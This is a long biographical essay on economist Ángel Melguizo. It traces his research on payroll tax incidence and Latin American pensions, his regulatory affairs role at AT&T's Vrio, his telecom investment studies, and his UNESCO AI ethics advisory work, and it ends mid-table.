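# The career of Ángel Melguizo, economist at the OECD, AT&T and ARGIA

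## From public finance in Spain to Latin America at the OECD, up to 2018

Ángel Melguizo is a Spanish economist who works on economic growth, public policy and digital regulation, with a focus on Latin America. He is founder and partner of the consultancy ARGIA Green, Tech & Economics and a senior research adviser at Oxford University's TIDE Centre. The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank where he was a visiting fellow, lists both posts in its biography, *Ángel Melguizo*.

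Melguizo turned to technology late in his career, after working for most of the two decades before 2018 on pensions, payroll taxes and government budgets, first in Spain and then in Latin America.

### The thesis: who really pays social contributions

Melguizo took his first degree and his doctorate in economics at the Universidad Complutense de Madrid. In the acknowledgements of the online edition of his thesis, *Cotizaciones sociales y el mercado de trabajo* (Melguizo Esteso, 2020), he recalls that his supervisor, José Manuel González-Páramo, suggested the subject at the end of 1998. Public grants supported the early years, including a stay at University College London. He defended the thesis on 3 March 2006 and received the top mark. Funcas, the research foundation of the Spanish savings banks, gave it a prize and published it.

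Its subject is social contributions, the payments that employers and workers make on wages to finance pensions and other benefits. In continental Europe they brought in between 12% and 16% of GDP, about a third of all tax revenue. The law fixes how much each side pays, but this may differ from how much poorer each side ends up, which economists call the incidence of the tax.

Suppose a firm pays a worker €1,000 a month plus €300 in employer's contributions, so the job costs it €1,300. The government then raises the contribution by €60. If the wage stays at €1,000, the job costs €1,360 and the firm bears the whole increase. If the wage falls to €940, the job still costs €1,300 and the worker bears the increase, even though the firm makes the payment. If the wage falls to €970, they share the increase equally. The firm may also recover the €60 by raising its prices, in which case its customers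 bear the increase.

According to most public finance textbooks, the wage should fall by the full amount. Melguizo tested this on Spanish data for 1964 to 2001. He estimated one equation for prices and another for private employees' unit labour costs, and checked whether contributions affected either in the short and the long run. He also estimated a version of Okun's law, which relates unemployment to how fully an economy uses its capacity, to measure structural unemployment, the part that remains when capacity use is at its average level.

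Contrary to the textbooks, Melguizo found that firms had borne all of the tax in the long run, without passing it on through lower wages or higher prices. José Félix Sanz Sanz, who reviewed the prize-winning theses in a Funcas journal (2007), reports that Melguizo also concluded that direct taxation played a significant part in the rise of Spain's structural unemployment.

That conclusion rests on only 38 annual observations, and Melguizo urges caution in his introduction. Economy-wide series hide the differences between skilled and unskilled workers, or between permanent and temporary contracts. His model also leaves out how closely people connect what they pay in with the pension they will get. This could matter a good deal, because workers have some reason to accept lower pay today if they regard the contribution as a deferred wage, but none if they regard it as a plain tax.

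The thesis also contained a long survey of other researchers' estimates, which varied with the statistical method, the period, the countries, the definition of the tax and the strength of unions and collective bargaining. Even for Spain, studies of labour taxation as a whole attributed much of the rise in labour costs and unemployment to it, while studies of social contributions alone found that wages absorbed them completely.

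Meta-analysis addresses this kind of disagreement by treating each published estimate as one observation and testing whether features of the studies explain the spread in their results. Melguizo and González-Páramo used it in "Who bears labour taxes and social contributions?", published in 2013 in *SERIEs*, the journal of the Spanish Economic Association. The Universidad Complutense de Madrid's research record, *José Manuel González-Páramo Martínez-Murillo*, lists a 2009 version whose title mentions only social security taxes. The project ran on and off for about fifteen years from the supervisor's first suggestion, through four changes of employer.

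### BBVA, the prime minister's office, and BBVA again

Melguizo wrote much of the thesis while working in the research department of Banco Bilbao Vizcaya Argentaria (BBVA), a Spanish bank with large businesses in Latin America. By his own count, he had worked there for five years when he finished it. He probably joined in 2000 or 2001, since a 1999 working paper on social contributions lists him at the Complutense, and the first BBVA paper on *Angel Melguizo*, his author page in the public economics index RePEc, dates from 2001. His papers at the bank dealt with consumption taxes, the eastward enlargement of the European Union, the spread of technology in Europe and the reform of Spain's contributory pensions.

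By 2007 Melguizo was working at the Economic Bureau of the Prime Minister, which advises Spain's head of government on economic policy. He gave that affiliation in *La incidencia económica de las cotizaciones sociales en España* (Melguizo Esteso, 2007), which presented the main results of his thesis. His title was *vocal asesor*, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's author page, *Ángel Melguizo*; English biographies translate it as "senior adviser". He was still at the Bureau in early April 2008, when he and Rafael Doménech, who had sat on his thesis committee, presented a paper on Spanish pensions at a Bank of Italy workshop in Perugia.

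He then returned to BBVA. Vial and Melguizo's *Moving from Pay as You Go to Privately Managed Individual Pension Accounts* (2008), a paper on Chile dated 18 June 2008, gives his title as principal economist for global trends at the bank. A summary of the Spanish pension paper from the same month, Doménech and Melguizo's *Projecting Pension Expenditures in Spain* (2008), also lists BBVA as his employer. Biographies such as the Wilson Center's *Ángel Melguizo* combine his two spells at BBVA into a single entry. The title of principal economist is certain only for the later spell.

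In the 1990s, several teams forecast trouble for Spain's pension system, but by the time of the paper it had run a surplus every year since 1999. People used the failed forecasts as a reason to stop discussing reform. In the Perugia slides for *Projecting Pension Expenditure in Spain*, Doménech and Melguizo (2008) respond by publishing a range of outcomes instead of a single projection, much as central banks do for inflation.

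Their arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand. Pension spending as a share of GDP is the product of:

- pensions paid per person aged 65 or over (1.14 in 2006)
- people aged 65 or over per person of working age (0.24)
- people of working age per employed person (1.50 × 1.09, for participation and unemployment)
- the average pension relative to output per worker (0.17)

The product of these figures is the 7.6% of GDP that Spain spent in 2006. In the central scenario, the second figure rises from 0.24 to 0.59 by 2060. Higher employment offsets some of that increase, but spending still doubles to 15% of GDP.

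| Scenario | Spending in 2060, share of GDP | Spending overtakes revenue | Reserve fund runs out | Change in yearly revenue needed from 2009, share of GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High spending | 18.0% | 2022 | 2035 | +1.06% |
| Central | 15.0% | 2025 | 2041 | +0.45% |
| Low spending | 12.8% | 2031 | 2052 | −0.17% |

The low-spending row is odd because the fund is empty by 2052, yet revenue over the whole period could fall slightly. Doménech and Melguizo do not explain how both can be true. The bigger problem was unlucky timing. Their central scenario put unemployment at 7.7% in 2010, but the financial crisis took it to around 20%. The scenarios covered slow and fast ageing, high and low pensions, and several speeds of convergence to Swedish levels of labour-force participation and American levels of unemployment, but none included a slump. Their more durable proposal was to publish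 a short table like this one every year, as the trustees of the US Social Security system do, so that debate starts before reform is unavoidable.

### Chile and the limits of incentives

Workers in Spain pay for the pensions of current retirees. Chile abandoned that arrangement in 1981. Since then, its employees have paid into individual accounts that private firms invest, and their pensions depend mainly on what they have saved. *Next Generation of Individual Account Pension Reforms in Latin America* (2011), an article in the US *Social Security Bulletin*, describes how several Latin American countries followed Chile from the 1990s.

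The Chilean reformers relied on the same distinction as Melguizo's thesis. They expected that if a payroll tax became personal saving, workers would have a reason to contribute and to take formal jobs, and formal labour would become cheaper. Joaquín Vial, BBVA's chief economist in Chile, and Melguizo assessed the results after 25 years, using an actuarial model that they calibrated to 2004 and ran to 2050.

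The system had worked well for steady contributors. Someone who paid in regularly and retired at 65 would easily reach the target pension of 70% of former pay. But most workers did not pay in regularly. In December 2005 the system had 7.3 million members, more than the labour force of 6.3 million, but only 4.1 million of them contributed. About 64% of workers contributed at some time, and roughly 40% did so steadily. The self-employed, about 30% of the labour force, were not required to contribute and seldom did. Many others moved between formal jobs, informal jobs and unemployment, which left gaps in their contributions.

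Women contributed for 43.8% of the time on average, against 59.8% for men, and could retire at 60. Over a 40-year working life, the women's average comes to about 17 and a half years of contributions, less than the 20 years required for the state-guaranteed minimum pension.

Incentives also failed to stop people from retiring early. Retiring a year early cut a pension by 6 to 7%, but about three quarters of retirees did it anyway. Vial and Melguizo put this down to myopia and impatience, and cite a 2002 survey in which 86% of Chileans planned their spending and saving no more than a year ahead.

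Vial and Melguizo conclude that the system was sound but that the state had to do more for low earners with short contribution records, as Chile had just begun to do. BBVA owned Provida, the largest pension manager in Chile with about 40% of members, which is a reason to discount the praise a little. The coverage figures are easier to trust because they reflect poorly on the private system. Vial and Melguizo also acknowledge that luck helped the funds earn slightly over 10% a year after inflation, when official projections had assumed 4 to 5%. They credit much of the difference to Chile's wider economic reforms.

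The switch also cost the state a great deal. Once workers pay into their own accounts, the government loses their contributions but still owes the old pensions. Chilean planners had expected these transition costs to be around 4% of GDP for 1985 to 2000. Melguizo's next paper was about these costs, and it also shows when he made his next move.

### Paris, Washington and Paris again

*Pension reform and fiscal policy* (Melguizo, Muñoz and colleagues, 2009), a set of slides for a workshop held from 26 to 28 March 2009, lists Melguizo and his co-authors under BBVA. The final version of *Projecting Pension Expenditure in Spain* (Doménech and Melguizo, 2009), from June, lists him at the OECD Development Centre. So he changed jobs in the spring of 2009, a year before his first OECD papers came out.

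The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a group of mostly rich countries that compares policies and advises governments. Its Development Centre studies developing and emerging economies, some of which are themselves members of the centre. In 2018 it had 52 members, including 24 emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil, according to The Diplomat in Spain's *España obtiene por primera vez la presidencia del Centro de Desarrollo* (2018). Javier Santiso, a BBVA colleague whom Melguizo thanks in his thesis, had also moved from the bank to the centre and became its director, as StrategicRISK's *Javier Santiso has been appointed director of OECD's development centre* reported.

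Melguizo then left for Washington to join the Inter-American Development Bank, which lends to governments in Latin America and the Caribbean. He was lead specialist in its labour markets and social security unit and coordinated its work on pensions. The World Bank's undated author page, *Angel Melguizo*, describes him as a former pension coordinator at the Inter-American Development Bank and "currently" a senior economist at the OECD in Paris. This page and his 2009 affiliation show that he worked at the OECD both before and after his time at the bank.

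His years in Washington are harder to date. His first run of OECD papers goes from 2010 to 2012, the development bank published his book on pensions in November 2013, and the Wilson Center links him to an event on the OECD's regional report for 2016. These dates suggest he was in Washington sometime between 2012 and 2015, but this is only a guess because publication dates lag behind jobs.

Informality connects Melguizo's work for the two employers. Informal jobs are outside the tax and social security system, which leaves workers without pension contributions or legal protection. A street vendor may be informal, as may a waiter whose employer pays cash and declares nothing. Where payroll contributions finance pensions, informal workers reach old age with little or no pension of their own. The pension system may also encourage informality. If firms bear the contributions, as Melguizo found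 for Spain, a declared job costs them more than an undeclared one, so the system discourages the jobs that fund it.

"Better Pensions, Better Jobs", the 2013 book that Melguizo wrote with Mariano Bosch and Carmen Pagés, links pensions to employment and aims at universal coverage in Latin America and the Caribbean. The three economists returned to the options for reaching it in a 2017 article for the *Journal of Pension Economics and Finance*. Melguizo had been working towards this since his first year of OECD publications. A 2010 policy note dealt with informal workers in the middle of the income scale, and a 2012 paper with Luis Carranza and David Tuesta considered matching contributions in Colombia, Mexico and Peru. Under a matching scheme, the state adds money to whatever a worker saves, so contributing brings an immediate reward. This is a stronger incentive than a distant pension, but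 workers may still prefer to have the money now. Chile's experience is a warning, because people who were not obliged to save still did not do so after personal accounts had replaced tax-like deductions.

### Budgets over the business cycle

Pensions are a claim on future government budgets, and at the OECD Melguizo studied the budgets themselves. In 2010 he published "Fiscal Policy in Latin America: Countercyclical and Sustainable at Last?" with Christian Daude and Alejandro Neut, another former BBVA colleague. Fiscal policy is countercyclical when it offsets swings in the economy. If a recession costs a government $2 billion in tax revenue, it can borrow to keep spending, which cushions the fall, or cut $2 billion of spending, which deepens the recession and is called procyclical. Sustainability limits this borrowing, because a government that borrows in every recession and never saves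 in a boom will run up debt until lenders stop. The title asks whether the region had finally managed both. The 2011 journal version omits "at last" from the title.

He returned to the question with Enrique Alberola, Iván Kataryniuk and René Orozco in "Fiscal policy and the cycle in Latin America", issued in 2016 by both the Bank of Spain and the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks. This paper focuses on financing conditions and fiscal rules. A government that wants to spend in a recession may find that nobody will lend to it at a rate it can afford. A fiscal rule, which is a standing limit on deficits, debt or spending, can help by reassuring lenders or hurt by forcing cuts during a recession. This is his most cited work in EconPapers' *Details about Angel Melguizo*, with 31 citations for one version and 29 for the other, though the two counts probably overlap.

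Melguizo also wrote with Daude on taxation and democracy in 2010. In 2012, the two wrote with Hamlet Gutiérrez on tax morale, people's willingness to pay taxes without the threat of inspection.

### Head of the Latin America unit

In his second period in Paris, Melguizo rose to head the Development Centre's Latin America and Caribbean unit. His main task was to coordinate the *Latin American Economic Outlook*, the OECD's annual flagship report on the region. Under a later head, Sebastián Nieto-Parra, the unit's work also included regional tax statistics and broad reviews of individual countries, according to the International Institute of Communications. The post required less of a specialist and more of a public advocate who could tell governments and other audiences what to prioritise.

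María Rodríguez heard him do so at a conference at the Casa de América in Madrid. In her undated report for the news site ALnavío, she lists his priorities as institutions, economic integration and a digital agenda.

He told the audience that institutions were "key", that only one Latin American in five trusted governments to do their job well, and that one in five thought tax evasion always justified. This is closely related to his work on tax morale, since a state that people do not trust has trouble raising money for the services that might earn their trust. In a blog post on the same theme for the Inter-American Development Bank, he began with an old joke that it does not matter if a politician steals so long as some of it splashes on the rest of us, and argued that Latin Americans had stopped finding it funny.

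He also claimed that a trade war would do half as much damage to Latin America if the region were better integrated. Rodríguez does not report the model behind this figure, so it is hard to judge. He linked integration to productivity, saying that Latin American workers had been three times less productive than Americans in the 1960s and were now four times less productive. Poverty had fallen, he said, but many of those who had escaped it were living on $5 to $13 a day and could fall back into poverty if growth failed. He distinguished them from an established middle class living on $13 to $70 a day. The lower-income group resembles the people in his pension papers, who are no longer poor but often have no insurance.

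The digital agenda was the newest item. Melguizo said that 46% of people in the region had no internet connection and only one in ten had broadband, and he complained that digitalisation was reaching firms and citizens too slowly. He presented this as a "second-generation" development challenge for countries that had already reduced poverty.

At BBVA, Melguizo and Manuel Balmaseda wrote about the spread of technology and productivity in Europe (2004) and about research and development as a factor of production in Spain (2007), but his publication list includes no paper on telecommunications networks or their regulation before 2020. His biographies have also changed with his jobs. The Wilson Center's version, from his OECD years, lists his specialities at BBVA as fiscal policy, long-term growth and Latin American pension reform. The International Institute of Communications' later *Ángel Melguizo*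 lists them as "new technologies, economic growth, and fiscal policy", without pension reform. By then he had left the OECD for AT&T, where he worked daily on the regulation of telecommunications and television in Latin America.

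## Regulatory affairs for AT&T in Latin America, 2018 to 2021

Melguizo became vice-president for external and regulatory affairs at DIRECTV Latin America, part of the American telecommunications company AT&T. He was in the post by 26 November 2018, the date on his slides for a workshop in Bogotá, *A view on the digital economy in Latin America* (Melguizo, 2018).

Someone who works in regulatory affairs represents a company to the people who write the rules it must follow. The work usually involves answering consultations on draft regulations, meeting ministers and legislators, agreeing common positions with other companies and speaking at conferences. On a conference speaker page, Melguizo said he worked from Bogotá and was "responsible for the company positioning on key regulatory topics". At the OECD he had also advised governments on what to prioritise, but AT&T had a financial interest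 in their decisions.

### What AT&T sold in the region

AT&T's pay-television business, Vrio, had 10.3 million subscribers in 11 countries in June 2021, according to AT&T. It traded as SKY in Brazil and as DIRECTV in Argentina, Barbados, Chile, Colombia, Curaçao, Ecuador, Peru, Trinidad and Tobago, and Uruguay. In Mexico, it sold only DIRECTV GO, a subscription to live and on-demand programmes over the internet. AT&T also had a mobile phone business in Mexico and 41.3% of a separate satellite broadcaster there, Sky Mexico, according to Digital TV Europe's *AT&T completes Vrio Corp sale* (2021).

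Melguizo's territory matched Vrio's. The International Institute of Communications lists Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Chile, Ecuador, Mexico, Peru, Uruguay and the Caribbean.

DIRECTV GO is an "over-the-top" (OTT) service, meaning that it delivers video over an ordinary internet connection, as Netflix does. Vrio therefore sold both the older product and its possible replacement. TelecomLead's *AT&T sells digital entertainment business Vrio* reported a net loss of 239,000 subscribers, partly offset by growth in OTT subscribers, and attributed the loss to the pandemic and economic pressures in Brazil.

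Satellite operators typically need licences and pay sector-specific charges, while a foreign streaming company can often enter a market without either. Lighter rules or lower taxes were very valuable to a business that was losing customers. Vrio's management treated regulation as a matter for senior people. When Manuel de Abelleyra stepped down as head of DIRECTV Latin America in December 2019, he stayed on as an adviser on regulatory affairs and piracy (Ramos-Weiner, 2019, *Michael Bowling named president DIRECTV Latin America*).

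### Panels and associations

As a company representative, Melguizo also co-chaired a working group on digital transformation in EMnet, a network for companies in emerging markets run by his former employer, the OECD. The Org, a site that publishes company organisation charts, lists him as a member of the Latin American policy group at GSMA, the mobile operators' association.

In August 2020 he joined the presidents of Claro Colombia, Telefónica Colombia and the Bogotá operator ETB on a panel about investment in networks. The organisers' premise was that operators needed legal certainty and flexible regulation to invest, according to the programme published by DPL News (2020). At another event that October, he argued that digitalisation, with privacy for people's data, could bring about the region's recovery, DPL News reported. He also spoke in a dialogue on the internet during COVID-19, alongside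 a Peruvian vice-minister and a Mexican telecommunications commissioner, according to the speaker list from the Organization of American States (OAS).

### The case he made in Bogotá

The November 2018 workshop on the future of television in the Americas was an event of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Melguizo began with the television market, which he divided into "traditional" companies and "entrants". He then turned to development economics, reusing material from his OECD years. One chart showed that the share of Latin Americans in poverty, defined as living on less than $5.50 a day, fell from 43% in 2000 to 25% in 2016, while the middle class grew from 23% to 35%. Another compared internet use across countries.

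His recommendations for regulation fitted on one slide:

- regional integration
- standards and consistency
- competition
- convergence in regulation and regulators
- flexibility, for example through regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try out a new service for a limited time under relaxed rules while the regulator watches. Convergence, which matters more for pay television, means that similar services should face similar rules, and perhaps a single regulator, whether they arrive by satellite, cable or internet. A government can achieve this by extending the television rules to streaming companies or by lifting them for everyone. Melguizo's slide does not specify which, but the choice mattered to AT&T because the first option would also have burdened DIRECTV GO.

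Vrio's later campaigning points to the second option. The Wilson Center (2023) described a meeting that Vrio sponsored in Washington in April 2023. By then, AT&T had sold Vrio and someone else held the regulatory post. Proposals at the meeting included "modern, light and flexible" regulation, minimal intervention, and lower or no special taxes on telecommunications services. Melguizo's 2018 list, which most regulators could have accepted, is milder and less specific.

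### What drives investment in networks

While at AT&T, Melguizo also tested part of the industry's argument with data. Jung and Melguizo (2020) asked in *Rules, institutions, or both?* whether countries with better regulation and public institutions attract more investment in telecommunications. His co-author, Juan Jung, worked at the Universidad Complutense and at Telecom Advisory Services, a consultancy. The *Journal of Cyber Policy* published the paper in 2022.

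In their model, a company chooses how much to invest so as to maximise its future cash flow. Expanding a network brings extra costs, such as delays and disputes, and a better environment reduces them. This leads to the equation they estimated:

log(investment) = country effect + β × log(existing capital) + θ × quality of the environment + error

The country effect controls for permanent differences between countries, such as size, so the estimate of θ depends on changes within each country over time. The data cover 15 countries from 2007 to 2017, which account for almost 90% of Latin America's GDP and population. Jung and Melguizo left out El Salvador, Honduras and Venezuela because their capital estimates were outliers.

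They measured regulation with an index from CAF, a Latin American development bank, and institutions with one from the World Economic Forum. They classed a country as "good" in a given year if its score was above that year's median and "bad" otherwise, reasoning that international operators rank the region's countries roughly, without weighing small differences in score.

The raw gap is large. Yearly investment averaged $75 per person where both regulation and institutions were good, and $26 where both were bad. Much of that could simply reflect richer countries having better governments. The regression gives smaller differences, all relative to countries where both were bad:

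| Institutions | Regulation | Coefficient | Extra investment, as reported | Extra investment, exact conversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | Bad | 0.316 | 31.6% | 37% |
| Bad | Good | 0.383 | 38.3% | 47% |
| Good | Good | 0.602 | 60.2% | 83% |

The last column differs because the equation is in logarithms. Reading a coefficient directly as a percentage works for small coefficients but understates the effect for large ones, so Jung and Melguizo reported smaller effects than their estimates imply. The estimates are also imprecise, as the first two coefficients are statistically significant only at the 10% level, the loosest of the usual thresholds. They grow somewhat when the equation includes year effects, income per person and the rural share of the population.

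Jung and Melguizo find that having both good rules and good institutions is better than having only one, but their estimate for the two together is 0.602, less than the 0.699 obtained by adding the separate estimates of 0.316 and 0.383. The same is true in all seven versions of the main regression that separate the cases. The second reform therefore seems to add less than it would have added alone, which fits their other finding, that good institutions partly make up for bad regulation and the reverse. These results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that good rules and good institutions are especially powerful in combination.

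They also estimate that investment in the region would rise by 13.5% if every country were good on both counts. By their definition this cannot happen, since some countries always fall below the median, so the figure makes sense only if the threshold stays where it was. The increase is also small compared with the investment needed. An industry estimate they cite put the investment required to reach OECD levels of connectivity at $161 billion up to 2025, $61 billion (about 61%) above the existing trend.

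### How far the results fit AT&T's position

The paper provides little evidence about whether fewer rules would bring more investment, though it seems at first to help a company that wants lighter regulation. In their theory, Jung and Melguizo associate suitable regulation with "flexible and business-prone environments", but half of the CAF index measures competition, judged by how concentrated the markets for broadband, mobile telephony, pay television, streaming and social networks are. The other half covers the regulator's authority and mandate, the regulatory regime, and cybersecurity and piracy. A country with a strong regulator and many rules could therefore score well.

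Piracy is a similar case. Good institutions did not make up for poor cybersecurity and piracy control, while countries with good control invested more even where institutions were weak (a coefficient of 0.52). Jung and Melguizo therefore called such control a priority for regulators. But their measure of it combines the share of licensed software with a cybersecurity score. It does not cover the theft of television signals, the kind of piracy that takes subscribers from a satellite broadcaster such as Vrio.

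Other results have no obvious tie to AT&T's interests. Good regulation was associated with the most investment where officials showed little favouritism and judges were independent (0.62). It did not reliably make up for weak property rights. Jung and Melguizo acknowledge that the sample is small, that the data do not separate mobile from fixed services or one operator from another, and that the model ignores the time reforms take to work.

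The preprint lists Melguizo's affiliation as AT&T and includes a disclaimer that the views are not the company's. The acknowledgements credit Lucas Gallitto of GSMA, who had moderated the August 2020 panel, for help with tax data. They also credit earlier research under a fellowship from the Inter-American Association of Telecommunications Companies (ASIET). Telecom Advisory Services supplied estimates for gaps in the investment data, and the firm's Raúl Katz had helped to develop the CAF index. Melguizo later joined the firm as principal economist, according to his biography in a report on telecommunications towers by Katz, Melguizo and Callorda (2025). The data and much of the advice came from people who work with the industry, though this does not make the estimates wrong.

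In slides on telecommunications policy, Méndez (2025), secretary general of the industry association ASIET, cited the paper for the claim that countries with better institutions and regulation receive 64% more investment. The figure matches the coefficient of 0.639 in Jung and Melguizo's preferred regression, but they had highlighted 60.2% as the most conservative result. Méndez presented a correlation across 15 countries as a benefit of good policy and left out the paper's cautions.

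### Does streaming replace pay television?

The second paper with Jung dealt directly with Vrio's market. In *Is your netflix a substitute for your telefunken?*, Jung and Melguizo (2022) asked how streaming and traditional pay television affect each other's sales in Latin America. The paper came out online in June 2022 and in the 2023 volume of *Telecommunications Policy*.

Two products are substitutes if people buy more of one when the price of the other rises, as with butter and margarine. They are complements if people buy less, as with printers and ink, and independent if purchases don't change. Jung and Melguizo built their model on a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) utility function, a standard formula for the satisfaction a household gets from a mix of two goods. The elasticity, σ, measures how readily the household swaps one for the other.

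When the price of pay television rises by 10%, the response of a household with a fixed video budget depends on σ. If σ is 2, the household cuts pay television relative to streaming by about 17% and moves money to streaming, so the two are substitutes. If σ is 1, it spends the same on each as before and its use of streaming does not change. If σ is 0.5, it cuts pay television only a little, spends more on it and has to cut back on streaming, so the two are complements. Jung and Melguizo estimated demand for both services together using non-linear least squares, which searches for the values that best fit the model to the data.

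Substitution hurts a pay-television company's business but helps its case before a regulator. If viewers treat Netflix and DIRECTV as alternatives, DIRECTV has more competitors and a smaller share of the market, and it can argue that unequal rules distort competition. If the two are independent, a regulator has more reason to treat pay television as a separate market. This question had been central to Melguizo's post at AT&T, which had ended by the time the paper appeared.

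Industry figures from outside the paper suggest that many homes kept both services. The research firm Business Bureau put the number in Latin America at 59.9 million (Ramos-Weiner, 2020, *59.9 million homes share pay-TV with OTT*). This does not rule out substitution, since a home with both can still drop one when prices change. In a survey by the consultancy The Competitive Intelligence Unit, cited by TVyVideo, 88.9% of pay-television households planned to keep or upgrade their subscription over the next six months, 6.0% planned to move to a cheaper package and 5.1% planned to cancel. Only 7% of those planning to cancel meant to switch to a streaming subscription, or about four in every thousand pay-television households. The survey measured intentions, however, and missed young households that never take out pay television.

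### The sale of Vrio and the end of the post

In July 2021 AT&T agreed to sell Vrio to Grupo Werthein, an Argentine investment company, and wrote down the business by $4.6 billion. AT&T expected to complete the sale in early 2022, but Grupo Werthein took ownership on 15 November 2021 (Grupo Werthein, 2021). The Org lists that same month as the end of Melguizo's AT&T post. The date is probably right, since the sale explains his departure.

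He may have stayed with Vrio for a while under its new owner. AT&T expected nearly all of Vrio's staff to move with the business, and The Org lists a second, undated post for him as vice-president of economic, external and regulatory affairs at Vrio Corp. By April 2023 Pedro Bentancourt held that title.

A second spell at Vrio would also help explain a conflict in the dates of Melguizo's ASIET presidency. The International Institute of Communications' biography, the only source for the presidency, says that the association elected him during his time at AT&T Vrio. But Vrio joined ASIET only in February 2022, judging by the headline of BNamericas' *Vrio joins ASIET in pursuit of the digital development of the region* (2022). Either AT&T was already a member itself and he represented it, or he was elected after the sale and the biography merged his two posts. The presidency is plausible for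 someone with his job, but its dates remain uncertain.

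## AI ethics at UNESCO and studies backed by Telefónica, 2022 to 2025

Around May 2022, about six months after AT&T sold Vrio, Melguizo became a regional adviser to UNESCO on artificial intelligence and ethics. According to a speaker biography from the M360 telecoms conferences, his tasks were to help put UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics into practice in Latin America, encourage partnerships between governments and companies, and lead research.

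The biography also calls him an external adviser to "leading telecommunication & media companies", without naming them. It is undated but gives both roles in the present tense, so he was apparently advising some companies privately while bringing companies into UNESCO's work.

### The UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It is not a treaty, so it does not bind them. Melguizo and three co-authors later wrote that every UNESCO member in Latin America had "ratified" it, which overstates what the governments had done.

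Melguizo (2023), in *America Latina y el Caribe La triple transición*, a set of slides for a summer course in Santander, reduced the text to four actions:

- protect and review data, and audit algorithms
- do not use AI for surveillance or for social scoring, which means rating citizens by their behaviour
- do not give AI systems legal personality, so that a person or an organisation remains responsible
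- work actively against climate change

UNESCO offers two tools for applying the text. A government and its advisers use the readiness assessment to review the country's laws, social conditions, economy, education and research, and technical infrastructure, and to decide what to fix first. The ethical impact assessment is for a single AI system. For example, before a ministry buys software that ranks applicants for a housing benefit, its officials work out who could lose from a wrong ranking, whether the data represent those people, and who can overrule the software.

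Governments in the region met to discuss the Recommendation in Santiago in October 2023 and in Montevideo a year later. According to Telefónica's *2nd UNESCO Ministerial Summit*, more than 20 countries attended the Montevideo meeting, which produced a declaration and a 12-month roadmap. The roadmap included a method for designing AI regulation and studies of discrimination in public safety. Telefónica's account does not mention Melguizo, so his role is hard to judge.

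### What he said about AI

In slides for a 2022 conference, Melguizo named unrepresentative data, correlation taken for causation, bias, and the makeup of programming teams as reasons AI systems go wrong. These problems can combine, as in a hypothetical credit model that a bank trains on past borrowers. Few informal workers have ever had a bank loan, so the data hardly cover them. The model gives lower scores to everyone from districts with higher default rates, even though living there did not cause the defaults. If nobody on the programming team comes from these districts, the team may not notice.

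He was more optimistic in a webinar on generative AI. The Guardian Nigeria's *Promising future, responsible challenges of Generative AI* reports that he called AI a general-purpose technology and cited McKinsey estimates that generative AI could add trillions of dollars a year to the world economy. He saw a chance for Latin America to develop new economic engines. He also warned that AI in its current form could worsen social problems through poor connectivity, market concentration and biased algorithms, harming vulnerable communities and even democracies.

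Speakers at such events generally agreed on most of this. The remark about market concentration was more pointed, because one of the other two speakers came from Microsoft. The other came from Telefónica, and both companies led the body that organised the webinar.

### Telefónica as partner and sponsor

On 25 May 2022 Telefónica, a Spanish telecommunications company with large operations in Latin America, announced a letter of intent with UNESCO to promote and apply the Recommendation. Trinidad Jiménez, the company's director of global public affairs strategy, and Gabriela Ramos, a UNESCO assistant director-general, confirmed the agreement. Telefónica (2022) said it would lead a business council for Ibero-America with UNESCO and other large companies from the region. The council would identify good practice and build technical skills in AI ethics. Its other co-chair, however, was Microsoft,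 an American company. Salesforce, Lenovo and GSMA also took part in the council's meeting in Montevideo.

One of Melguizo's three tasks at UNESCO was to build partnerships with companies. His 2022 slides mentioned pilot work with Telefónica.

The second link is Fundación Carolina, a Spanish public-private foundation for educational and scientific cooperation with Latin America. Telefónica's collaboration with the foundation goes back more than 20 years, according to the company's *Digital Transition*. Together they ran the research programme "Inclusive and Sustainable Digitalisation in Latin America", which had already produced a book on digital rights, according to The Diplomat in Spain. Melguizo co-wrote the programme's 2023 study.

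Telefónica was a partner in work he advised on and sponsored a book he co-wrote, but there is no evidence that it employed him. It could have been one of the unnamed companies he advised, though there is no evidence for that either.

### Global Gateway and the report for CAF

The 2023 study is about European funding. Global Gateway is the European Union's programme for financing infrastructure abroad. The European Commission says the programme aims to mobilise up to €300 billion, which includes public funds and the private investment the Union hopes to attract. The EU-LAC Digital Alliance, launched in March 2023, is a framework for cooperation on digital policy between the Union and Latin America and the Caribbean. Its early projects included an extension of BELLA, a data cable between the two regions, and two centres for using European satellite data on disasters and climate.

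Melguizo first worked on the subject with Gustavo Beliz and Víctor Muñoz in a 2023 policy report for the development bank CAF. They assessed the region's digital progress and proposed technical and financial cooperation that could become part of Global Gateway. Their proposals had four strands: secure connectivity for everyone, digital skills and public services, more advanced industries, and "global financial diplomacy", which covered European finance and shared rules on privacy, tax and AI.

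At a summit in Brussels on 17 and 18 July 2023, European leaders promised to mobilise €45 billion for the region by 2027. In slides he presented in Santander eight days later, Melguizo credited the programme with connectivity in Colombia, 5G in Central America and AI in Argentina. But he wrote that its resources were relatively limited, that it left out the large markets for AI and 5G, and that it barely used the links between digital, green and social policy.

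He returned to the Digital Alliance in a 2025 paper for Fundación Carolina and the European Council on Foreign Relations. In it, Sánchez, Acevedo and colleagues (2025) argue that worsening geopolitics makes closer ties between the two regions urgent, and that digital cooperation is a unique opportunity to build them.

### What €45 billion would do for growth

In *Digitales, verdes y aliados*, Aguilar, Melguizo and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the effect of the promised money. They counted 18 of the roughly 130 projects announced in Brussels as strictly digital, or about 30 on a loose definition. If funding were proportional to the number of projects, digital projects would get about €9 billion.

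Their model is a production function, which links a country's output to its capital, its labour and the efficiency with which it uses them. In its simplest form:

growth = α × growth of capital + β × growth of labour + growth of efficiency

If α is 0.4 and the capital stock grows by 3%, capital adds 1.2 percentage points to growth. Efficiency, or "total factor productivity", is the growth left after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour. Aguilar and colleagues split capital into physical and technological, and labour into skilled and unskilled. They also let technology and skills raise efficiency, reasoning that know-how spreads between firms.

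They applied the model to 16 economies that account for 95% of the region's GDP and compared three scenarios with a baseline from International Monetary Fund forecasts.

| Scenario, 2024 to 2027 | Total investment | Share for technology | Workers who become skilled | Yearly growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
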